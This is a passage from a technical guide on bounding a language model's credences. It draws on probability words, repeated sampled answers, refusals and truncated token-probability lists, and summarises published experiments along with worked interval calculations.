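In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open ones such as Mistral-7B. In the first condition, each model rated each expression ten times, giving a single number from 0 to 100 each time.

On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do in Mosteller and Youtz's figures. Models and people agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The models also disagreed most with one another on this word.

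Apart from the three fixed points, models tended to give higher numbers than people for both negative words such as "unlikely" and positive ones such as "likely". The shift was about 2 points larger for the negative words, but Petridis and colleagues consider that difference only suggestive. The shift brings the totals for opposites closer to 100. "Likely" and "unlikely" total about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

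In the second condition, the models also had to explain their numbers. Explaining usually made a model's answers more consistent across tries, but it did not remove the upward shift, and it moved some of the smaller models further from the human figures. A few models gave answers that did not fit the task. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" 50 or 90 per cent, and GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" 1 per cent after considering how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. For "possible", several of the strongest models became less consistent, perhaps because explaining the word brought out its competing meanings.

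Petridis and colleagues warn that a person who reads "side effects are unlikely" will underestimate the probability the model assigns to them. This follows only if the model chooses words the same way it interprets them, which the first two conditions don't test.

### From a round trip to an interval

Petridis and colleagues' third condition comes closer. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase represented. They repeated this 150 times per model and scored each model by the average distance between the original number and its answer.

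GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, 4.5 points. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that gives only *k* different numbers must miss by at least 25/*k* points on average, which is 1.7 for the 15 numbers GPT-5.5 used. Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had errors of 26.3 to 27.7, roughly level with always answering 50. That strategy would give an average error of 25 over the whole scale, but with only 30 random starting numbers its average could easily be 27 or 28.

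Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's final numbers 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would do as well. Only Mistral-7B did no better than chance under every correction they used to account for testing 19 models. Llama3-8B was borderline, and the other two showed some real connection between their first and final numbers.

A model's words may still be useful for bounding its credence when its round trip is poor, because the bound needs only the first half, from number to word. GPT-5.4 nano seems to fail mainly in the second half, from word back to number, since its choice of words was about as stable as most models'. Gemma4-8B had a better round trip, with an error of 20.7, but used about three different phrases when given the same number five times.

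To build a production interval, an auditor can keep the first half and repeat it many times across the scale. Suppose a model gives these answers in 30 tries at each number:

| Number shown | Words chosen |
|---|---|
| 50 | "even chance" 30 times |
| 55 | "even chance" 18, "likely" 12 |
| 60, 65 and 70 | "likely" 30 times each |
| 75 | "likely" 24, "very likely" 6 |
| 80 | "likely" 5, "very likely" 25 |
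| 85 | "very likely" 30 times |

In the auditor's tests, "likely" appears from 55 to 80 per cent. The auditor didn't test between 50 and 55 or between 80 and 85, so a safe interval for the word is 0.50 to 0.85. If the same model's stated meaning for "likely" is 75 per cent, and the auditor treats this as a number rounded to the nearest 5, the interval is only 0.725 to 0.775, which leaves out most of the credences that produce the word.

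Because the choice of word is partly random, the definition of the identified set needs a small change:

*B*(*w*) = { *b* : P(*w* | *b*) ≥ *ε* }

Here P(*w* | *b*) is the probability that the model chooses word *w* when its credence is *b*, and *ε* is a cut-off such as 0.10. Without a cut-off, the set would include almost every credence, because a model that samples its words has some chance of producing nearly any word. Credences outside the set remain possible, but with a cut-off of 0.10 the model would choose the word less than 10 per cent of the time at those credences. A word with a 10 per cent chance of being chosen would fail to appear in thirty tries about 4 per cent of the time, and in five tries, the usual number in Petridis and colleagues' experiment, 59 per cent of the time.

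As with the urn test for numbers, the auditor must also assume that the model describes its own credence of 0.7 with the same word it gives for a 70 in the prompt. Matching a word to a number is also a translation exercise. An auditor could get closer to ordinary use by showing the model pictures of marbles, as van Tiel and colleagues did, and asking about the next draw.

### When the model's opinion changes the meaning

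The probability a model assigns to a word such as "unlikely" can depend on the statement it describes. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought it was. When the models could not know whether the statement was true, seven of the ten models matched the most common human answers better than an average person did.

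Belem and colleagues then used trivia statements, half true and half false. The answer should have depended only on the speaker's word, but six of the better models gave numbers that averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap for "possible" was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect. On another 400 statements, nine of the ten models again gave significantly different numbers for true and false statements, with gaps of up to 17 points.

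These models dated from 2024 and were interpreting someone else's words, so a model's own choice of words may not shift in the same way. But the results do show a problem with asking a model to define its terms afterwards. If a model has called a claim "possible" and an auditor asks what percentage it meant, the answer may reflect its opinion of the claim more than the meaning of the word. The answer could be a useful new report about the claim, but the auditor shouldn't use it to interpret the model's other statements. To find out what the word means, an auditor should use neutral statements on several subjects and, if the intervals differ, allow for all of them.

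### Training a model to follow fixed bands

A developer can try to train a production rule into the model instead of discovering one. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of several thousand factual questions. For each answer, they estimated how often the model's other answers did not contradict it. They called this rate the model's confidence and added the matching hedge from a fixed table: "possible" for rates above 0.40 and up to 0.55, "likely" up to 0.70, "quite likely" up to 0.80, and so on. Then they fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers.

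This rate measures how consistent the answers are, and treating it as a credence requires a further assumption. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) favour the same kind of target in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. On their account, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, whether or not the answer is right.

Eikema and colleagues scored how closely the hedges matched the rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no relationship. The three models they tested started at 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, and the better version of the training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy on the questions fell by at most 3.6 percentage points in the model they checked.

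Even so, an auditor can't take the intervals directly from the table. A score of 0.78 means that the hedge and the rate differ by 0.22 on average, with each level of confidence weighted equally, and that is more than the 0.15 width of the whole band for "likely".

Some of the mismatch comes from the training data. With ten answers per question, each answer has nine others to compare with. If the true rate is 0.60, the correct hedge is "likely", which requires five or six of the nine to agree. That happens only half the time, so half of those answers carry the wrong hedge. A model that learned perfectly from these examples would still use different hedges for the same true rate. More samples per question would help, but the auditor should measure the trained model's production intervals anyway.

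### Confidence in an answer, or readiness to stand by it

A stable production rule has limited use if the words express something other than a credence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, either on a scale of ten labelled steps or as a number. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this stage when it rated its confidence.

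In four models tested on two sets of multiple-choice questions, the labelled ratings only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.53 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.05 to 0.26 higher at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. Probabilities computed from the answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, scoring 0.62 to 0.80, but mostly were no better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than at predicting whether the answer was right.

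This pattern could arise even if the ratings are honest estimates of correctness. If a model stands by every answer rated above some threshold, its ratings will predict the decision well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer.

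This is less of a problem for bounding a credence than it sounds. A model that firmly believes a wrong answer will express high confidence and stick with that answer, so its words will track its decisions better than they track the truth. If a credence is the probability that best explains a model's decisions, Kumaran's result partly supports using the words. But a model's readiness to commit to an answer may also reflect a general habit of answering or a reluctance to say "I don't know". In that case, a word such as "confident" bounds a mixture of the credence and these tendencies, and separating them requires further assumptions.

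### What the order of the words can establish

A stronger probability word reliably indicates a higher credence only if the words' production intervals don't overlap. An auditor who doesn't have the intervals and assumes only that stronger words mean higher credences would infer that a model has a higher credence in a claim it calls "very likely" than in one it calls "likely". But the intervals overlap in the round-trip example, so "likely" could come from a credence of 0.80 and "very likely" from 0.75.

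Order alone usually can't rank two averages, even without any overlap. Suppose a model calls all ten statements about history "likely". Of ten statements about chemistry, it calls five "unlikely" and five "very likely". Both of the following readings keep the words in order:

| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "likely" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "very likely" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
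| Average for history | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average for chemistry | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The average credence is higher for history on the first reading and for chemistry on the second, and the words alone give no reason to prefer either reading.

Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, make this argument about surveys in which people call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Without an assumption about how happiness varies within each category, we can be certain that group A's average is at least as high as group B's only if nobody in A chooses the lowest category, nobody in B chooses the highest, and the share of A in the highest category is at least the share of B in the middle one. Bond and Lang checked nine well-known findings about happiness, and none met these conditions.

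The last condition is needed because A can use higher probability words than B overall and still have a lower average credence. Suppose 60 per cent of A's statements are "likely" and 40 per cent "very likely", while 40 per cent of B's are "unlikely" and 60 per cent "likely". If "likely" covers credences from 0.6 to 0.8, with "unlikely" just below that range and "very likely" just above it, all of A's credences could be at the bottom of their ranges and all of B's at the top. A's average would then be 0.68 and B's just under 0.72. Credences, unlike happiness, have limits at 0 and 1, but the conditions are the same as long as the boundaries between the words are unknown.

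Reversals that are possible in principle may require an implausible reading of the scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) recalculates about 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60 per cent of the results can change sign if any spacing between the answers is allowed, but only about 25 per cent can if the spacings are limited to the mildly uneven ones that the paper's experiments suggest people use. The experiments tested people using rating scales, so they don't show which spacings are plausible for a model's probability words. An auditor would need production data to determine that.

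When only the order of the probability words is known, comparing groups by their medians is safer than comparing them by their averages. If the median statement is "very likely" in one group and "likely" in another, the first group has the higher median credence under any reading of the words that preserves their order. If both medians are the same word, order alone can't show which group's median credence is higher.

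All of these comparisons assume that both groups of statements follow the same production rule. In the happiness surveys, Bond and Lang rejected the corresponding assumption every time they could test it, although the tests assumed a particular family of distributions. With only three categories they couldn't test it, because happier people and people with lower standards for saying "very happy" would give the same answers. Similarly, when an auditor compares two models, one may use "very likely" more often because its credences are higher, or because it uses the phrase for credences above 0.75 and the other model uses it only above 0.90.

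## Repeated sampled answers to one question

Suppose an auditor asks a model 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, whether a bridge will open on schedule, and the model answers "yes" 18 times. To infer the model's credence from this count, the auditor must estimate the *sampling probability*, the probability that the model answers "yes" to this prompt, and then work out which credences could produce it. More samples improve the estimate but don't help with the second step.

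### Estimating the sampling probability

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, comes directly from the binomial distribution. For 18 "yes" answers out of 20, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. The lower limit is the sampling probability at which 18 or more "yes" answers would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper limit is the one at which 18 or fewer would. For 180 out of 200, the interval would run from 0.85 to 0.94.

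The textbook formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.77 to 1.03 here, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this formula can be unreliable even in large samples. When the true probability is 0.005, a nominal 95 per cent interval from 592 draws contains it only 79 per cent of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 0.70 to 0.97 here. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider because it guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage whatever the true probability is, so it suits an auditor who would accept a looser bound to reduce the risk of a wrong one.

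### Three reporting rules

The credences that 18 "yes" answers allow depend on how the model turns a credence into an answer.

Under *matching*, the model answers "yes" with a probability equal to its credence, so enough samples would point-identify the credence. With twenty samples, the credence lies between 0.68 and 0.99.

Under the *best-guess* rule, the model always gives the answer it thinks likelier. Credences of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce "yes" every time, so the identified set is 0.50 to 1, and more samples would not narrow it. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, derived this bound for surveys that ask people whether they will do something, such as have another child. He assumed that people give their best prediction and treat both kinds of error as equally bad. To apply the bound to a model, an auditor has to assume the same about its answers.

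A model that strictly follows the best-guess rule with a fixed credence can give 18 "yes" and two "no" answers only if that credence is exactly one half. The model may instead slip occasionally and give the opposite of its best guess. If it slips less than half the time, a sampling probability of "yes" above one half still means a credence above one half, and here the whole Clopper–Pearson interval is above one half. Alternatively, the model may reason before answering and reach a different credence on each run. If 90 per cent of runs end above one half, the average credence over runs could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95, so it could be below one half.

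Under a *cut-off* rule, the model says "yes" when its credence exceeds some threshold, which needn't be one half. The threshold might be much higher for a question about whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If the auditor knows only that the cut-off is between 0.3 and 0.8, a steady "yes" means the credence is at least 0.3, and a steady "no" means it is at most 0.8. If the cut-off could be anywhere, neither answer rules out much. Adding "uncertain" as a third answer creates two cut-offs, and Manski warns that the answers are hard to interpret if the cut-offs vary between respondents in unknown ways.

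| Reporting rule | Credences allowed by 18 of 20 | With unlimited samples at the same frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Best guess, with occasional slips | 0.50 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Cut-off between 0.3 and 0.8, with occasional slips | 0.30 to 1 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Cut-off unknown | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

### Which rule models follow

If the auditor defines the credence as the model's output probability, matching holds by definition. Otherwise the auditor needs evidence of matching, and that evidence differs between kinds of model.

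Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and called each model 100 times per probability. When told to answer "1" with a probability of 45 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2 per cent of calls. All eight models switched abruptly from "0" to "1" when the requested probability reached about 50 per cent, and raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum had almost no effect. In a more realistic task about assigning gene fragments, five models correctly calculated that they should answer "A" 40 per cent of the time, but they almost never answered "A".

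As in the urn test, the probability was in the prompt, so these models may follow a different rule when they answer from their own knowledge. But the result is a reason not to assume matching. When the requested probability was exactly 50 per cent, Gemini's choices depended on the words themselves and on their order. Across eleven pairs of words, it chose the word the experimenters were tracking 75.5 per cent of the time when that word came first and 62.6 per cent when it came second. At 49 per cent, it never chose the tracked word, even when it came first. So a mixed set of answers, such as 18 "yes" out of 20, might come from a credence of one half and a preference for the word "yes".

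The best case for matching comes from base models, which are trained only to predict text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, drawing 50 answers per question. They compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. For base models that answered without reasoning first, the two nearly always agreed closely. They attribute this to the training objective. If answers with a 70 per cent share were right only 60 per cent of the time, the model could predict text better by lowering their probability, and training should already have made such an easy improvement.

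This explanation applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It usually can't when it has to reason to reach a result. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was usually right but often had only a weak plurality, so its frequency understated its reliability. The explanation also doesn't cover training on rewards or preferences, and many chat models in the experiments were overconfident. Even where frequencies match accuracy, they match on average over many questions, which doesn't establish the model's credence in a particular statement.

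### Undoing the temperature

The sampling probability also depends on the temperature. When a model answers with a single token and has only two options, the correction is simple. Let *p* be the probability of "yes" at temperature 1, and *q* its probability at temperature *T*. Temperature divides the log-odds:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = *q*^*T* / (*q*^*T* + (1 − *q*)^*T*)

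Suppose *q* is known to be 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, but the provider doesn't disclose the temperature and the auditor assumes it is between 0.5 and 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the original odds were the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so *p* is 0.75. At 1.5, they were 27 to 1, so *p* is 0.96. The identified set for *p* is therefore 0.75 to 0.96, and more samples can't shrink it. Sampling error from only twenty answers would widen the range to between 0.59 and 0.999.

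At temperature zero, the model always picks the more likely token, so its answers show only the sign of the log-odds. This is the best-guess rule applied to token probabilities. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that token probabilities varied between runs of the same prompt even at temperature zero, so the sign may be unstable near a tie.

The sampling temperature may be unknown in practice. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, ran several commercial models through command-line tools that gave no control over the sampling settings. Some interfaces also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If an interface keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95 per cent, a "no" with a probability of 4 per cent never appears, so unanimous answers can't distinguish a "yes" probability of 0.96 from 1, however many are sampled.

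If an interface shows token probabilities, the auditor can read *p* directly, although some interfaces return only some of the probabilities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this at temperature 1, replacing repeated sampling with a single trial. Neither the direct reading nor the formula captures all the uncertainty of a model that reasons at length, because the model has resolved much of it by the time it writes its answer. In Kumaran's tests, answer-token probabilities did not have the advantage in reasoning models that they had in other models. The reasoning models' own confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers better in four of seven comparisons.

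### Grouping answers by meaning

Models rarely answer an open question with the same words every time, so an auditor has to group answers that mean the same thing before counting them, as in the triage example. Nakkiran and colleagues do this with a *collapsing function*, which assigns each reply to a class of answers. For mathematics they mostly extract the final number, and for other questions a second language model reduces each reply to a short standard answer and groups the results.

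The grouping affects the bound whenever a reply is ambiguous. Suppose the 18 "yes" answers about the bridge include two that read "yes, unless the weather is bad". The share of "yes" answers is 0.90 if the auditor counts those two as "yes" and 0.80 if not. An auditor who can't decide should take the lower Clopper–Pearson limit for 16 out of 20 and the upper limit for 18 out of 20, which gives a range of 0.56 to 0.99. Replies that fit no class also need to be counted. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) keeps them as a separate category, and treats the frequencies as a measure of how stable an answer is under one fixed prompt.

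### Changing the wording

A frequency from one prompt may not carry over to another with the same meaning, as with the effect of word order on Gemini's choices. In Jhang's experiments, models gave a probability for a statement about an everyday scene before and after learning a new fact. The stated probability moved less in the expected direction when the prompt introduced the fact with "Someone said that" than when it said the model had "learned" the fact. The difference was 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 model configurations. But hearsay is weaker evidence, so a model could reasonably have a different credence after it. To test sensitivity to wording alone, an auditor should change only features of the prompt that don't affect the evidence, such as the order of the options.

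Suppose the auditor writes five versions of the bridge question, asks each one twenty times, and gets 18, 17, 19, 12 and 18 "yes" answers. Pooling them gives 84 out of 100 and an interval of 0.75 to 0.91. Pooling assumes the answers are independent draws with one common probability, but the version with 12 differs from the others by more than chance would usually explain. Taking the overlap of the five separate intervals is worse, since the result, 0.75 to 0.81, is narrower than the pooled interval only because the versions disagree.

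The auditor should report all five frequencies and their range, 0.60 to 0.95. If one version reflects the credence but the auditor doesn't know which, the bound under matching has to cover all five intervals, from 0.36 to just below 1. If the target is an average over wordings, each wording counts as one observation, however many times the auditor repeats it. Jhang handles a similar problem by resampling whole items, each with all its answers. The auditor could resample wordings the same way, but five are too few for the method to be reliable. The auditor would learn more about the average from the same number of answers by asking twenty versions five times each.

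### Sampled against stated confidence

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared sampled confidence with the confidence the model stated, using Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. They measured sampled confidence as the share of four answers that agreed. It was worse at separating right from wrong classifications, scoring 0.573 against 0.661 for stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance. Its average gap from actual accuracy was also larger, at about 30 percentage points against 24.

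Four samples are too few to estimate the sampling probability precisely. Even if all four agree, its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.40 to 1. More samples would probably help, but perhaps not enough to close the gap, since the probability of the answer token, which has no sampling error, scored only 0.623. Even a precisely estimated frequency may be hard to interpret. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that very low and very high frequencies are good guides to whether a mathematical answer is right, while frequencies in the middle are ambiguous.

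These scores measure correctness, not closeness to the credence, but they show that the two reports aren't interchangeable. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* reaches the same conclusion without using correctness. When the researchers asked a model for the probabilities of its own choices, its answers differed markedly from the probabilities implied by its actual choices.

### Several estimates in one reply

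Asking for several estimates at once takes fewer queries than repeated sampling. Jhang asked models for five probabilities, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. This reduced the share of extreme answers (5 per cent or less, or 95 per cent or more) from 29.6 to 4.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 42.0 to 4.9 per cent for OLMo-2-7B, and from 25.2 to 14.4 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

For the two small models, though, the averages also followed the evidence less well. Their average movement in the right direction fell by 43 and 68 per cent, and they moved in the wrong direction more often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, movement in the right direction fell by only a tenth. A less extreme number is therefore not necessarily closer to the credence. The spread of the five estimates was typically 8 to 18 points, and using it as a bound requires the same assumption as using a stated range. The estimates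 are also not independent samples, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

Yang and Zhang show how strongly answers in the same reply can depend on each other. When they asked for two answers in one reply, with "1" at a probability of 49 per cent, Gemini almost always gave "0" first and then "1", apparently to balance the pair. A binomial interval doesn't apply to such answers because it assumes they are independent.

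### Drift under repeated questioning

Answers can also shift systematically as they accumulate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question again and again in one sequence, and read the probability of each option at every step. An answer that the model has just drawn from its own probabilities brings no news about the world. It may move the probabilities in a particular sequence, but the average over many possible sequences should stay where it was. This is the *martingale property*:

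E[*θ*ₙ₊ₖ | first *n* answers] = *θ*ₙ

Here *θ*ₙ is the set of option probabilities after *n* answers, and E is the average over possible continuations. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the sequence started with five answers the model had given independently.

Kim and colleagues treat the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. Without independent answers at the start, the settled probabilities favoured the right option on only 50 per cent of commonsense questions. With five independent answers at the start, the figure was 78 per cent, the same as when the model answered directly. They argue that adding those answers leaves the average settled belief unchanged, but a 28-point gap is hard to reconcile with that.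 The instruction to produce a list may itself push the model towards varied answers, much as Gemini balanced its pairs.

An auditor should start a new conversation for every sample. If the only record is one conversation with twenty answers, the first is an ordinary report, but the other nineteen can't be counted as further draws from the same sampling probability.

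## Missing probabilities and refused answers

If a model refuses to give a probability for a statement, its credence in that statement could be anything from 0 to 1. An auditor can still bound the model's average credence over n statements, because each refusal can change the average by at most 1/n.

### Worst-case bounds for an average

Suppose an auditor asks a model for its credence in 200 statements. The model gives a number for 150 of them, with an average of 0.70, and refuses the other 50. Let *m* be the refused share, here 0.25, *A* the average of the stated credences, and *M* the unknown average credence in the refused statements. The overall average weights the two groups by their size:

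average credence = (1 − *m*) × *A* + *m* × *M*

The auditor knows everything on the right except *M*. If no credence can be lower than *L* or higher than *H*, neither can *M*, so

(1 − *m*) × *A* + *m* × *L* ≤ average credence ≤ (1 − *m*) × *A* + *m* × *H*

The distance between the lower and upper bounds is *m* × (*H* − *L*), the missing share times the range. In the example, the average credence lies between 0.525 and 0.775, a width of 0.25. These bounds are sharp, because the model could have a credence of 0 in every refused statement, or of 1 in every one. Molinari traces the derivation to Manski's 1989 work. If the stated credences are rounded, the auditor uses the lowest possible value of *A* in the lower bound and the highest in the upper bound. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 widens the bounds only slightly, to 0.51 and 0.79.

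The median can be easier to bound than the average. If 50 of 200 credences are missing, the median of all 200 must lie between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the 150 stated ones, whatever the missing values are. If the middle third of the stated credences runs from 0.70 to 0.80, the overall median is in that range. The method works as long as the model refuses fewer than half of the statements.

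### Why refusals are unlikely to be random

Some honesty benchmarks drop the refused statements. Doing so here gives a single figure, 0.70, but requires assuming that the refused statements resemble the answered ones. Molinari points out that the data can never refute this assumption, since they contain nothing about the missing values.

Evidence from outside the data can make it implausible that a model's refusals are unrelated to its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and computed its confidence in each answer from its token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline, which the model chose 56.6 per cent of the time. For every 0.1 of extra confidence in the first round, the model was about 12 percentage points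 less likely to decline, and at a confidence of about 0.77 it was equally likely to answer or decline. They told the model in the prompt that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so a different prompt might move that point.

Three other models behaved similarly, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, refused too rarely to analyse. Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly. Pushing them towards a pattern associated with high confidence cut refusals to 7.0 per cent, and pushing them the other way raised refusals to 66.5 per cent. This is good evidence that low confidence causes refusals.

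The GPT-4o figures also allow a rough check on the worst-case bounds, because in the first round the model answered the questions it later declined. In the second round it got 30.0 per cent of all questions right and 13.4 per cent wrong. Its accuracy on all questions would therefore be 30.0 per cent if every declined answer were wrong and 86.6 per cent if every one were right. Treating the refusals as random gives an estimate of 69.1 per cent. In the first round, when the model had to answer every question, it got 63.7 per cent right, which is within the bounds but below that estimate. The check is only rough because the two rounds used different prompts, which might have changed the model's answers.

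### Assumptions about what the model refuses

An auditor might assume that a model would do no better, on average, on the questions it declines than on those it attempts. This *monotonicity* assumption fixes the direction of a relationship but not its size. In the GPT-4o example, it lowers the upper limit from 86.6 to 69.1 per cent. If the auditor also assumes that the model would do at least as well as chance on the declined questions (25 per cent with four options), the lower limit rises from 30 to about 44 per cent. The first-round figure of 63.7 per cent is still within these limits.

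The assumption is different for credences in statements. A model that is unsure whether a statement is true has a credence near 0.5, so if it refuses when unsure, the missing credences are from the middle of the scale, not the bottom. In the example of 200 statements, the auditor could assume that the average credence in the refused ones is between 0.2 and 0.8, which puts the overall average between 0.575 and 0.725.

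But a model may refuse to discuss a sensitive topic even when it is nearly certain of the facts, so the auditor should sort the refusals by their apparent reason. If the model says "I'm not sure" in 30 of the 50 refusals and declines to discuss the topic in the other 20, the auditor can apply the range of 0.2 to 0.8 to the first group and the full range of 0 to 1 to the second. The overall average is then between 0.555 and 0.745.

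Some replies that look like refusals contain an answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) records abstentions and attempted answers separately because one reply can contain both. A reply such as "I can't be certain, but probably yes" is a coarse report, and an auditor who counts it as missing makes the bounds wider than necessary.

### Using a second signal

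Often nobody knows whether the missing answers tend to be higher or lower than the reported ones. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, note that people with very low and very high earnings are the least likely to report them, and that customers with extreme opinions are the most likely to leave reviews. Their method needs no assumption about the direction of the difference. It uses a second signal available for every case, including those with no answer.

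The calculation was developed for customer ratings, but it also works for credences. Suppose the 150 stated credences take only three values: 15 are 0.1, 45 are 0.5 and 90 are 0.9, which again gives an average of 0.70. The auditor also has a probe that flags statements the model seems to believe. It flags 20 per cent of the statements at 0.1, 60 per cent of those at 0.5, 80 per cent of those at 0.9, and half of the refused statements.

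The auditor now assumes that, for statements with the same credence, the probe flags refused and answered ones at the same rate. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of refused statements with credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, then

0.2*a* + 0.6*b* + 0.8*c* = 0.5, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Many combinations satisfy this. The average refused credence is lowest, at 0.40, when a quarter of the refused credences are 0.1 and the rest are 0.5. It is highest, at 0.50, when half are 0.1 and half are 0.9. The average over all 200 statements is therefore between 0.625 and 0.65. Without the probe, it would be between 0.55 and 0.75, given the same three possible values.

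The probe doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it flagged statements at the same rate regardless of the credence, the bounds would not change. For larger problems, Chen and colleagues find the lowest and highest averages by linear programming, a standard way of searching all the combinations that satisfy such equations.

The method was tested on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models acting as customers determined which ratings went missing, and language models given other prompts assessed the conversations to provide the second signal. The mean width of the bounds on the average rating fell from 2.05 points to 0.23. Simple factual questions, such as whether the customer's problem had been solved, worked especially well. When prompts described the customer's personality, the signal could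 reflect the customer's willingness to leave a rating as well as the rating itself.

Because the missing ratings were simulated, the experiment doesn't show that the key assumption holds for real customers who stay silent. The observed data can't test the assumption either. Chen and colleagues suggest relaxing it gradually and reporting how quickly the bounds widen. With a model's refusals, the main danger is that the probe reacts to whatever triggers the refusal. If a sensitive topic both makes the model refuse and sets off the probe, the flag rates from answered statements don't apply to refused ones.

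### Lists of the most probable tokens

Services that reveal token probabilities usually return only the most probable tokens, often no more than 20 at each position, and some models return none. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rejects requests for token probabilities from reasoning models. When a list is available, the *missing mass* is the total probability the model assigned to answers not on the list. At a single token position, it is 1 minus the sum of the returned probabilities.

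The missing mass is often small. *HALT* (2026) finds that the top 20 tokens hold between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the probability across 12 models. But the list may still omit an answer the auditor needs. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), lists of 200 tokens contained every answer label for only 78.6 per cent of questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The missing labels carried little probability. This is expected because a token that isn't on the list can't be more probable than the least probable token on it. If the 20 returned tokens total 0.97 and the least probable has a probability of 0.001, a missing label has at most 0.001, even though the total missing probability is 0.03.

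Dixon gives an example with a larger gap. A language service returns probabilities for phrases that express two of four possible states, 0.55 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The remaining 0.20 is split between the other two states in unknown proportions, so the full list could be anything from (0.55, 0.25, 0.20, 0) to (0.55, 0.25, 0, 0.20). The ℓ₁ distance between these two extremes is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. This is the set's *diameter*, the largest ℓ₁ distance between any two lists in it.

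Two common shortcuts would hide this uncertainty. Setting the unreported states to zero leaves a total probability of only 0.80. Rescaling the reported probabilities to total 1 raises the first from the reported 0.55 to 0.69. *HALT* rescales its lists this way, which does little harm when the missing mass is at most 5 per cent. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) instead adds an "other" token to hold the remainder. This keeps the total at 1, but treating "other" as a single answer understates how spread out the probabilities may be.

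Missing mass adds the most to a measure of spread such as entropy when it is divided evenly. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) uses an even split to get an upper limit. A missing mass of 0.05 spread evenly over 30 tokens adds about 0.46 bits, nearly half the entropy of a fair coin toss.

### From phrase probabilities to a posterior

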